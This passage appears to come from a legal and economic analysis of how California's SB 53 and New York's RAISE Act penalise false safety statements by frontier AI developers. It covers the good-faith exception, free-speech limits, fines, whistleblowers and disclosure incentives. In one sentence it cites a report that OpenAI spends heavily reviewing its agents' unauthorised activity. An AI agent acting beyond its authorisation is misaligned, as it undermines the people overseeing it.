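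In the second case, Larkfield's chief executive tells a television interviewer, "We have found no evidence that this model could help anyone make a biological weapon." Two weeks earlier, the head of testing had sent her a memo describing such evidence, but she had not read it. She may have been honest, unless she avoided the memo because she suspected what was in it. But she made a claim about what the company had found without asking the people who would know, and a court would very probably call that unreasonable. The attorney general could win without proving that she knew about the evidence.

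The third mistake is a forecast. In January, Larkfield writes on its blog, "We do not expect any model we build this year to reach our biological danger threshold." It has good reasons to think so. In June, an unreleased model reaches the threshold, and Larkfield leaves the post online without a correction. The exception is written in the past tense, which suggests that a court should judge the forecast by what Larkfield knew in January. On that basis, the forecast is exempt.

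Neither false-statement clause expressly requires a developer to update a forecast, and the 1995 safe harbor states that it creates no duty to do so. Some securities courts distinguish a duty to update from a duty to correct a statement that was already wrong when the company made it, for example because of a calculation error it discovered later. If Larkfield repeated the January forecast in an interview in September, that would be a new statement, and by then it would be neither honest nor reasonable. If Larkfield released the model, its transparency report would have to summarise the June results. If it used the model only in-house, it would have to send the state a summary of its risk assessment, but the public might never see a correction.

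### Why California added the exception

The exception was in the bill by 5 September 2025. The committee analysis lists it as a concession to opponents but gives no specific reason for it. The other concessions listed include a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030.

These changes did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. In a letter about the 5 September text, they complained that a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" could punish "good-faith developers" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The exception does not address that complaint because it does not affect penalties for late or incomplete documents.

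The analysis does not mention a stronger reason for the exception. The July text had no exception, so a developer that reported the best available science could have broken the law if later research proved the science wrong. That rule would also have been harder to defend under the First Amendment.

### Free speech

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) that governments may ban misleading commercial speech. California and New York can therefore penalise careless falsehoods in an advertisement for an AI model.

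A system card is harder to classify, because it describes a product but also contributes to scientific and political debate. The California Supreme Court took a broad view of commercial speech in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), which concerned press releases and letters in which Nike defended conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court treated factual claims about a company's own operations as commercial when the company made them to promote sales. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case without ruling on the question. Under *Kasky*, many factual claims in a system card would probably count as commercial speech.

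Outside commerce, even a deliberate lie can have constitutional protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime, though no opinion had a majority. The justices who voted to strike it down distinguished it from laws against fraud, perjury and lying to officials, which target more specific harms. The AI laws are easier to defend than the medal law because a false statement must be material and concern a danger to life or property, or the measures against that danger. But they also apply to careless speech, and they may cover an essay or a speech on AI policy.

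Two other decisions concern the burden of proof. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court allowed a state to sue charity fundraisers for fraud, but stressed that the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew their claims were false. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), it held that California could not make taxpayers seeking an exemption prove that they had not advocated overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that speakers who have to prove their innocence will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

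If the attorney general sued over a policy essay, the developer could cite both cases to argue that it should not have to prove its good faith. A court might then shift the burden to the state for non-commercial speech, or read the clause to cover only commercial claims. Neither would much help a developer that misreported a test result in a sales brochure.

Opinions on public questions have even stronger protection. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a defamation case against a newspaper, the Court confirmed that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provable as false before anyone can be held liable for it. "Our testers found no dangers" can be proven false, unlike "the benefits of this model outweigh its dangers."

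Many of the statements at issue will appear in documents that the states require developers to publish. The leading case on compelled disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

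*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows the limits of that rule. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and penalised material misrepresentations in the reports. The federal appeals court that covers California held that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contentious political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce it.

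A developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to give an opinion on a disputed subject, the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. California could reasonably answer that the law covers the developer's own products and procedures and lets it choose its own danger thresholds. A test result is also much closer to the factual information in *Zauderer* than a definition of hate speech is. The required risk assessments are more vulnerable than the factual parts of a transparency report, because they call for judgments that experts dispute. The good-faith exception helps California here, because a developer does not risk a fine for an honest and reasonable judgment that proves wrong. If a court struck down some of the disclosure duties, SB 53's severability clause would keep the false-statement clause in force as far as it can operate without them.

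### Does the exception protect precision or self-deception?

The main argument for the exception is that it protects developers who make precise statements. "The model refused 4,912 of 5,000 dangerous requests" would be false if someone had miscounted or mislabelled some answers. "The model reliably refuses dangerous requests" is much harder to disprove, so without the exception, a developer that cared only about avoiding fines would choose the vaguer sentence. The exception lets a developer that counted carefully publish the figure and use its test logs to show that it was honest and reasonable.

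Even with the good-faith exception, giving an exact figure is legally riskier than making a vague statement. A developer that gets a figure wrong has to rely on a defence that it probably must prove, while a developer that is vague enough may never need one. The exception reduces the legal risk of being precise, but the incentive to be precise has to come from elsewhere, such as customers who want figures or officials who refuse to accept vague reports.

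A sceptic would object that the exception also protects people who have persuaded themselves of something convenient. The staff who judge a model's safety usually work for the company that wants to sell it, and they can sincerely come to believe that an ambiguous test result is reassuring.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) demonstrated this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and offered them money for accurately predicting the judge's award. Participants playing the injured person predicted much higher awards than those playing the defendant. When participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file, the gap narrowed, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28 per cent to 6 per cent. A bargaining exercise is very different from a safety evaluation,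 but participants' predictions favoured their own side even though they were offered money to be accurate.

The good-faith condition cannot exclude self-deceived beliefs, because the people who hold them are being honest. The reasonableness condition has to exclude them instead. It should work fairly well for factual claims, since a court can compare a claimed number of tests with the logs. It will be less effective for conclusions. Whether a model is "below the danger threshold" may depend on how much weight to give one ambiguous result, and many of the specialists who could advise a court work for AI developers.

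Courts do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. A judge could likewise decide that AI developers generally read their test results too optimistically. But deciding how to interpret a biological-weapons test is harder than seeing that a tug needs a radio. Without an accepted standard, courts will probably tolerate a wide range of conclusions.

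The burden of proof would narrow that range somewhat. If the developer has to show that its conclusion was reasonable, it will want a record, made at the time, of the evidence it considered, any objections from its staff and its answers to them. Having to show this could discourage staff from putting their doubts in writing. A developer can limit its risk by publishing the test result and the reasoning separately from its conclusion, so that readers can judge the conclusion for themselves.

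The exception therefore protects precise reports of fact quite well, and it probably protects some self-serving conclusions too. It does not excuse breaking a precise promise. If a developer's framework promises "at least 40 hours of expert testing" and the developer does only 38 because of an honest mistake, the developer has still failed to comply with its framework.

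## Penalties, and the case that they are too weak to matter

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each materially false or misleading statement that the good-faith exception does not cover. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply when a developer fails to publish or send a compliant document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework.

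Both statutes tie the fine to the severity of the violation, but neither defines severity. SB 53's penalty section, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists no factors for a court to weigh. An antitrust provision in the same code with the same $1 million limit, *section 16755.1*, directs courts to consider factors such as how serious the misconduct was and how long it lasted. Judges will probably look at similar factors under the AI laws. It is harder to guess whether they would treat a deliberate lie about a small danger as more severe than a careless mistake about a grave one.

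### How the maximums fell

New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment cut both by 90 per cent, as Morrison Foerster noted.

California's maximum also fell from $10 million to $1 million, but very few violations could ever have led to the higher fine. The California Legislature's committee analysis of July 2025 proposed three tiers:

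| Violation | Maximum fine in the July 2025 proposal |
|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation |
| Knowing but without such a risk, or unknowing but with one | $100,000 |
| Knowing and with such a risk | $1 million the first time, $10 million after that |

Under the July proposal, only a developer that knowingly created a serious danger more than once could have faced a $10 million fine. The maximum for a first such violation was $1 million, the same as in the enacted law, and the maximums for lesser violations were lower. A developer that carelessly published a false statement without endangering anyone would have risked $10,000, or nothing if it was a first violation and the developer corrected it in time. The enacted law has a single limit of $1 million and no grace period, though the severity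 rule should keep fines for minor mistakes far below that.

The vetoed SB 1047 had much harsher penalties. If a developer's violation led to death, injury, theft or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have started at about $10 million and risen with training costs. The California Legislature's September 2025 analysis called SB 53's penalties "much more lenient".

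### Who can sue, and which companies pay

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. New York's act also rules out any private right of action, so a customer or a rival company cannot use it to sue a developer. California's penalty section restricts only suits over the civil penalty and does not mention other remedies, which may leave room for private suits under older laws.

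A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law in both states, but neither act sets a fine for doing so. Fast-growing companies are also exempt from fines at first, because the $500 million test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $400 million in 2027 and $5 billion in 2028 would not face the acts' fines until January 2029.

A $1 million fine could ruin some small companies, so legislators had a reason to spare them. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made this point in opposing SB 53, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very capable model.

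### What counts as one violation

Neither act explains how to count violations, and the counting method could matter more than the limit on each fine. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, publishes a false test result in a system card, a blog post and a sales page, and leaves all three online for 100 days.

| What the court counts | Violations | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
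| The falsehood | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each publication | 3 | $3 million | $7 million |
| Each publication on each day | 300 | $300 million | $898 million |

The New York figures depend on the $3 million limit applying to every violation after the first, even within one lawsuit. The act does not settle whether it does, and Larkfield could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it comes after a court has penalised the company.

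Counting each publication as a separate violation fits the text best, because both acts penalise a developer that "makes a statement". Daily counting is unlikely, because California's legislators generally write it into the statute when they want it. *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, in a separate AI transparency law, makes each day of non-compliance a separate violation. California's *Financial Code section 5310* also allows daily fines, but normally caps them at $5 million, or at the amount the violator gained or somebody else lost if that is higher. SB 53 has no similar rule on gains, so the maximum penalty stays the same even if a developer gains $50 million from a lie.

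If a court did count hundreds of violations, the developer could invoke the constitutional bans on excessive fines. In *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2005), the California Supreme Court said courts should consider the defendant's culpability, the harm, the fines in similar statutes and the defendant's ability to pay, though the last factor would be little help to a very rich developer.

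One act of misconduct can also lead to two violations, as when a developer skips a test that its framework requires and then claims to have run it.

Under the amendment published by the New York State Senate, the state's new office can separately charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that false information in its ownership disclosure goes uncorrected, or $365,000 over a year. The office only has to give notice and hold a hearing, and does not need the attorney general to sue.

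### Older laws against deception

A false safety claim can have consequences beyond the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both states already had general laws against deceiving the public. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Department of Justice, the remedies include an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. The False Advertising Law has the same maximum fine, and *Business and Professions Code section 17536* allows local prosecutors as well as the attorney general to sue for it.

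Fines of $2,500 per violation can add up to far more than $1 million because courts have counted many violations in a single case under these laws. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person the company had misled. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in fines for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had found more than 270,000 violations and set the fine at only $1,250 for each. If Larkfield sent 2,000 business customers a brochure with a false safety claim, the maximum fine under the Unfair Competition Law alone could be $5 million.

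The older laws may also apply to smaller developers. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates almost any other law, so a small developer's false statement about catastrophic risk could lead to a fine and an injunction even though SB 53 sets no fine for it.

Private plaintiffs might be able to use the same route. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a federal banking statute that gave them no right to sue. Plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and they can seek only the return of what they lost and an injunction. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the same court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money. A company that bought access to an AI model because of a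 false claim about its safeguards could make a similar argument.

The good-faith exception may not protect a developer against these claims. A practice is "fraudulent" under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. SB 53 does not declare honest and reasonable statements lawful for every purpose.

New York's General Business Law forbids deceptive practices aimed at consumers and allows fines of up to $5,000 per violation. Section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business without proving an intent to deceive. The attorney general can ask the court to order changes and repayment. Conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, so a single published falsehood could be enough. The RAISE Act expressly preserves remedies under existing law.

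These older laws work best for claims that help sell something. A false statement in a confidential filing, or in an executive's essay on AI policy, might not be a deceptive business practice. The AI laws matter most for such statements, because their text does not require a sale, a customer or a public audience.

### Why critics think the laws are too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. Its first complaint is that developers write their own standards. The group reads the law as allowing a company to publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Such a framework, if honest, would contain no false statement. Because a company can weaken an inconvenient promise, it also has less need to lie about keeping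 it.

The group contrasted SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act that New York first passed, which required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The 2026 amendment removed both provisions, so the criticism now applies to New York's law too.

The second complaint is that nobody routinely checks what developers write. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and therefore to catch only "fairly egregious cases". This is a serious weakness for a false-statement rule in particular, because outsiders can tell when a transparency report is missing but not when a company ran 50 tests and reported 500.

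If the critics are right, a developer has no legal reason to make its claims more exact, and none to make them vaguer either.

### The arithmetic of a lie

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is about 0.0014 per cent of that. For a developer that has only just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, it is 0.2 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its agents' unauthorised activity, so two days of review cost more than the maximum fine.

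The prospect of a fine is worth even less than the fine, because the company might never have to pay it. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person who cares only about money will break a rule if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For these laws:

expected fine = chance that the state discovers the falsehood, sues and wins × number of violations × fine per violation

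If the state has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a lie, a 50 per cent chance of then suing, and a two-thirds chance of winning, the overall chance of a fine is 10 per cent. Nobody has data on the real figure, so the table shows several possibilities, along with California's maximum fine per violation and how long a company that earns $70 billion a year would take to earn that amount.

| Chance of a fine | One violation | Fifty violations |
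|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 (23 seconds) | $2.5 million (19 minutes) |
| 10% | $100,000 (45 seconds) | $5 million (38 minutes) |
| 50% | $500,000 (under 4 minutes) | $25 million (about 3 hours) |
| 100% | $1 million (7.5 minutes) | $50 million (over 6 hours) |

The developer's gain from lying is a better benchmark for the fine than its revenue, since even a huge company can care about $1 million. Suppose a false test result lets the developer release a model a week early, and this raises that week's revenue by 1 per cent, or about $13.5 million. Even if the state were certain to catch the lie and win the maximum fine for one violation, the developer would still gain more than $12 million. If the chance of a fine were 10 per cent, a court would have to count about 135 violations for the expected fines to cancel the gain.

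Careless mistakes are different because a company gains little from them and can often prevent them cheaply. If publishing a wrong figure carries a 10 per cent chance of a $200,000 fine, avoiding the error is worth up to $20,000 to the company, and checking the figure against the test logs should cost far less. The fines may therefore be large enough to make developers check their facts but much too small to deter a profitable lie.

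### Costs beyond the fine

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) described the $1 million cap as "a high ceiling" that would probably encourage companies to comply and keep good records. It is high by the standards of California consumer law, where fines of $2,500 or $5,000 per violation are common, but the companies it applies to are unusually rich.

A better reply to the critics is that a lawsuit burdens a company in ways beyond the fine. The attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue, and a contested case can make internal messages public and put executives on the witness stand. Before suing in *People v. Exxon Mobil* (2019), for example, New York's attorney general investigated the oil company for three years over what it had told investors about the costs of climate change. Exxon handed over millions of pages, and its former chief executive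 testified at the trial. The company won, but only after four years of legal work.

The same case shows why an attorney general might hesitate, because the state spent four years on it and recovered nothing. Some California statutes reduce that risk. Civil Code section 1749.8.4, for example, lets the attorney general recover legal fees and expert witness costs after winning. SB 53's penalty section has no such provision. A dispute over biological-weapons tests would need expensive experts, so a state could easily spend more than $1 million to win a $1 million fine.

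The attorney general can get more than a fine by adding claims under older laws. California did not rely on small fines when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the suit alleged unfair or fraudulent practices and a public nuisance. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the state wanted the company to change its practices and give up profits. An order to change how a company tests its models could cost it far more than $1 million. The possibility of such an order is a good answer to the claim that lying carries no serious consequences, but it doesn't show that the new fines add much to the laws California already had.

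Damage to a company's reputation could also cost more than the fine. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances, and estimated that the companies lost 7.5 times as much from damaged reputations as from all their legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found almost no reputational loss when companies broke environmental laws. Their explanation was that polluters mostly harm strangers, while a company that falsifies its accounts harms the people it does business with.

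A false statement about catastrophic risk has something in common with both. A bank that relied on a developer's claims about safeguards may switch to another developer if it learns they were false. But most victims of an engineered disease would not be the developer's customers, and customers who are happy with the product might not leave over a danger to other people. The reputational penalty will probably be larger for lies about safeguards that customers depend on than for lies about dangers to the public.

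### How the state might find out

Employees are the most likely source of evidence, because they can compare what the company publishes with what happened. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company if they reasonably believe the developer has violated the act, including by making unlawful false statements. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on any investigation.

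A press officer who notices a false claim in a draft is probably not a covered employee under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law should still protect the officer, because it covers employees who report violations of any state statute. Outside testers have less protection. The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in September 2025, even though a hired tester may be the first to learn that a company has misreported the results. New York's general labour law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking and also covers many individual contractors.

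Protection from retaliation is a weak incentive to come forward. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Neither AI law offers a reward. Many employees of AI companies own shares in their employer, so an honest report could cost them a great deal of money.

The California attorney general's office is also developing in-house expertise through a programme on AI oversight and accountability, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report that cites a Reuters interview with the attorney general. The office said in October 2026 that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, and asked the public for information about cybersecurity incidents (California Department of Justice's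 *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must also publish an annual, anonymised summary of employees' reports, which should give a first indication of whether employees are using the reporting channel.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. These could also help California and New York, because a developer that publishes one framework nationwide would have an outsider checking the same promises it makes in those states. If an audit found a broken promise, the attorneys general there could try to subpoena the evidence.

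An auditor can check only promises that are clear enough to test. The audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53 would have addressed this problem. The auditor would have had to assess whether the developer had followed its framework and identify any passages too unclear to determine compliance.

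## The case that liability makes disclosures more specific

SB 53's supporters expected it to hold AI companies to what they publish about safety. They talked mostly about accountability and fair competition, and much less about how specific the published claims would be. But economists have reasons to think that punishing lies also encourages honest companies to be more specific.

### What the supporters said

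State Senator Scott Wiener announced the disclosure rules in July 2025. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented them as a way to write developers' voluntary safety commitments into law and put the large companies on equal terms. That September, he acknowledged in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the disclosures would be "more high level" than those the European Union's AI Act requires companies to send privately to a government agency. He argued that publishing them would make companies more accountable. In February 2026, when the law had been in force for only a month, Wiener said it was too soon to judge it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

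The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a press release (Encode AI, 2025), Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, welcomed the bill for codifying companies' voluntary commitments. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project said it would ensure "visibility into how AI developers are keeping their AI systems secure". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action gave at least as much attention to the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. When Newsom signed the bill, she said Californians could now hold developers "accountable to the public interest", according to the Economic Security Project, an affiliate of her group.

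In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed making it illegal for a laboratory to lie about following its own framework. Existing whistleblower protections would then cover employees who reported the lie, and the authorities could concentrate on "purposeful misconduct". SB 53's clause also covers false statements made carelessly.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September, arguing that without it, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It also wanted lawmakers to later require more detail about tests and safeguards, so it evidently did not expect SB 53 alone to be enough. That December, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025) quoted the company's view that transparency commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly", though a developer can still drop them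 by publicly revising its framework. By 2026 Anthropic was asking states for tougher laws. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Midas Project, a watchdog group, among SB 53's supporters. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said a company need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). He was accusing OpenAI of failing to meet even that standard, which OpenAI denied. Johnston's point was that the duty is easy to meet, and he did not claim that it would make companies' plans more detailed.

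### Claims that a careless company cannot safely copy

Suppose a bank is choosing between two AI developers. Larkfield, the fictional company from the earlier examples, paid outside specialists to attack its model's safeguards for 400 hours. Its rival Marbury, also fictional, paid for 40. If lying has no consequences, both companies can advertise 400 hours, and the bank learns nothing from either claim. Larkfield then has little commercial reason to publish the figure, or to pay for the other 360 hours.

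A penalty for lying can make Larkfield's claim more believable even if it does not stop every liar. Suppose 100 developers claim to have done 400 hours of testing, but only 50 of them did. The claim is then true half the time. If the penalty persuades 40 of the other 50 to drop the claim, 60 developers still make it and 50 of them are telling the truth, so it is true 83 per cent of the time. A customer can reasonably pay more for that assurance.

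For the penalty to separate the two companies completely, publishing the figure has to be worthwhile for Larkfield but not for Marbury:

chance that an honest developer loses in court × cost of losing < value of being believed < chance that a liar loses in court × cost of losing

The value of being believed is the extra profit that the claim brings in. Suppose Larkfield, which is honest, has a 1 per cent chance of losing a case over the claim, and Marbury, which would be lying, has a 10 per cent chance. If losing costs $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, Larkfield should publish when the extra profit is more than $10,000. But Marbury will copy the claim if the extra profit is at least $100,000, and a contract with a bank could easily be worth more than that.

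The credibility argument is stronger if losing a case also means a court order, claims under older laws and lost customers. If these consequences brought the total cost to $100 million, a lie would pay only if it was worth more than $10 million. The argument therefore depends much more on these consequences than on the new fines.

One objection is that honest companies can end up in court too. A precise figure gives an investigator something to check, and even a company that wins has to pay its lawyers. If Larkfield's chance of losing were 8 per cent instead of 1, a $100 million loss would deter it from publishing any claim worth less than $8 million. A heavier penalty would not help, because it would raise Larkfield's and Marbury's expected losses in the same proportion.

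The good-faith exception reduces Larkfield's risk of losing a case, but not its legal bills. Better detection of false statements would help more than heavier fines. A whistleblower or an auditor with access to the testing records would make Marbury far more likely to be caught, while Larkfield's records would support its claim.

The claim also has to be specific enough to disprove. Marbury can advertise "extensive outside testing" at almost no risk, so Larkfield cannot set itself apart by using that phrase.

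If the credibility argument is right, developers that already publish a lot should favour a law against lying. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, noted that Anthropic already published detailed system and risk documentation and was the only major developer to support SB 53 openly, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. This fits the argument but is weak evidence for it, because a company that already discloses also benefits when a law requires its rivals to do the same work. Lobbying positions can also change. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

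### Why silence can look like bad news

Marbury could also avoid lying by leaving out its testing hours. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why silence may not help a company in that position, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Both considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can keep quiet about it but cannot lie. Buyers know that a seller with good news would share it, so they take silence as a sign of poor quality. That gives the better sellers a reason to disclose, and each disclosure lowers buyers' opinion of the sellers who stay silent. Economists call this unravelling.

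Suppose four developers run the same test, which measures the percentage of attacks that a model's safeguards stop. Larkfield scores 90, Norcott 70, Ostler 50 and Marbury 30. Customers know the four scores but not which company got which. If no company publishes its score, customers assume each one scored the average, 60.

| Companies still silent | Score that customers assume for each | Company that gains most by publishing |
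|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, Norcott, Ostler, Marbury | 60 | Larkfield, with 90 |
| Norcott, Ostler, Marbury | 50 | Norcott, with 70 |
| Ostler, Marbury | 40 | Ostler, with 50 |
| Marbury | 30 | None: customers can work out Marbury's score |

Ostler scored below the average for the four companies, so at first it benefits while none of them publishes. It publishes only because Larkfield and Norcott already have, and customers would otherwise assume it scored 40. Customers end up knowing all four scores, although no law required anyone to publish.

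Large developers already have to summarise their results, but unravelling could still affect whether they disclose details they are allowed to omit, such as an exact score or the number of hours behind it. Anthropic suggested something similar in its response to a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, writing that transparency can lead companies into "positive-sum competitions with one another". It did not claim that customers would treat silence as bad news.

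The AI industry's record before 2026 gives little support to the conclusion some economists have drawn from the 1981 result, that banning lies is enough because competition will lead companies to disclose the rest. General laws against deceiving customers already applied, yet SB 53's findings describe developers' reporting as inconsistent. Tran mentions the criticism of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for opaque safety testing and a lack of public reporting. xAI may have lost some customers by not reporting, but evidently not enough to make it publish what Anthropic did. A supporter of the economists' view could reply that the older laws were less clear about safety claims, so customers had less reason to trust the companies that did publish.

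### Where the unravelling argument breaks down

The result needs several conditions, and frontier AI developers meet few of them fully.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Companies cannot get away with lying | Partly: lying is illegal, but the state may not find out |
| The company knows its own quality | Partly: it knows what tests it ran, but may not know how dangerous the model is |
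| Readers know what the company could disclose | Partly: large developers must report on their assessments, but they choose the tests |
| Readers can compare companies | Mostly not: there is no common test |
| Readers treat silence as bad news | Doubtful: in a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), readers were not suspicious enough of silence |
| Publishing costs less than the company gains from it | Sometimes: details can help competitors or attackers |

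The cost of publishing can stop the process halfway. Suppose each point on a developer's assumed score is worth $1 million to it, and publishing costs $15 million because rivals can learn from the details. Before that cost, Larkfield gains $30 million by publishing and Norcott gains $20 million, so both still publish. Ostler would gain only $10 million, so it does not. Customers then assume a score of 40 for both Ostler and Marbury, which is too low for Ostler and too high for Marbury. Robert Verrecchia analysed this kind of partial silence in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

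Redactions also weaken the argument. An honest redaction can look the same to a customer as one that hides a bad result, so customers cannot safely assume that every redaction hides one.

#### Readers may be unable to grade the claims

Comparing scores is a bigger problem. Larkfield's 90 is better than Norcott's 70 only because both companies ran the same test. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. If Norcott had used much harder attacks, its safeguards could be the better ones. A developer could even choose an easy test so it could publish a high score without saying anything false.

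A common test would make scores comparable but could quickly become outdated. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this concern about the precise tests he saw in California's vetoed 2024 bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic likewise warned in its July 2025 proposal that evaluation methods go out of date within months. A law that lets developers improve their tests also makes the results harder to compare.

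Developers can also publish precise results selectively. Suppose a company runs 20 tests and publishes exact results for only the five that went best. Readers who do not know about the other 15 cannot take them into account. A court might treat the report as a half-truth, but somebody would first have to discover the missing tests. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes the California Report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient because "companies can distort public understanding".

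The best answer to this objection is that most readers do not have to evaluate the claims themselves. Outside evaluators, insurers and watchdog groups can read the documents and publicise what they find, just as many drivers look up a car's safety rating without studying the crash-test data. This should work well when a company's system card contradicts its framework, because a specialist can compare the two documents. It is less useful for deciding which of two developers has the safer model, because even specialists need comparable results to do that.

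#### Developers may not know their own risk

A developer cannot tell customers what it does not know. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who supported SB 53, told a state Senate hearing that he had never seen a technology "less well understood by the people who are building it". He compared AI development to alchemy, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers*.

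This is a serious objection to expecting exact statements about the danger itself. Larkfield may have no sound way to calculate whether the chance that its model contributes to a biological attack is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. Publishing either figure would give readers false confidence, and a penalty for lying would not make a reliable estimate possible.

But Larkfield does know how many hours its testers worked, which version of the model they used and how many attacks succeeded, and liability can reasonably push it to report those facts more exactly. It can also be specific about what it does not know, for example by stating that its testers had no access to a laboratory and so could not check whether the model's instructions worked. The case for more specific disclosure is therefore much stronger for descriptions of tests and safeguards than for estimates of risk.

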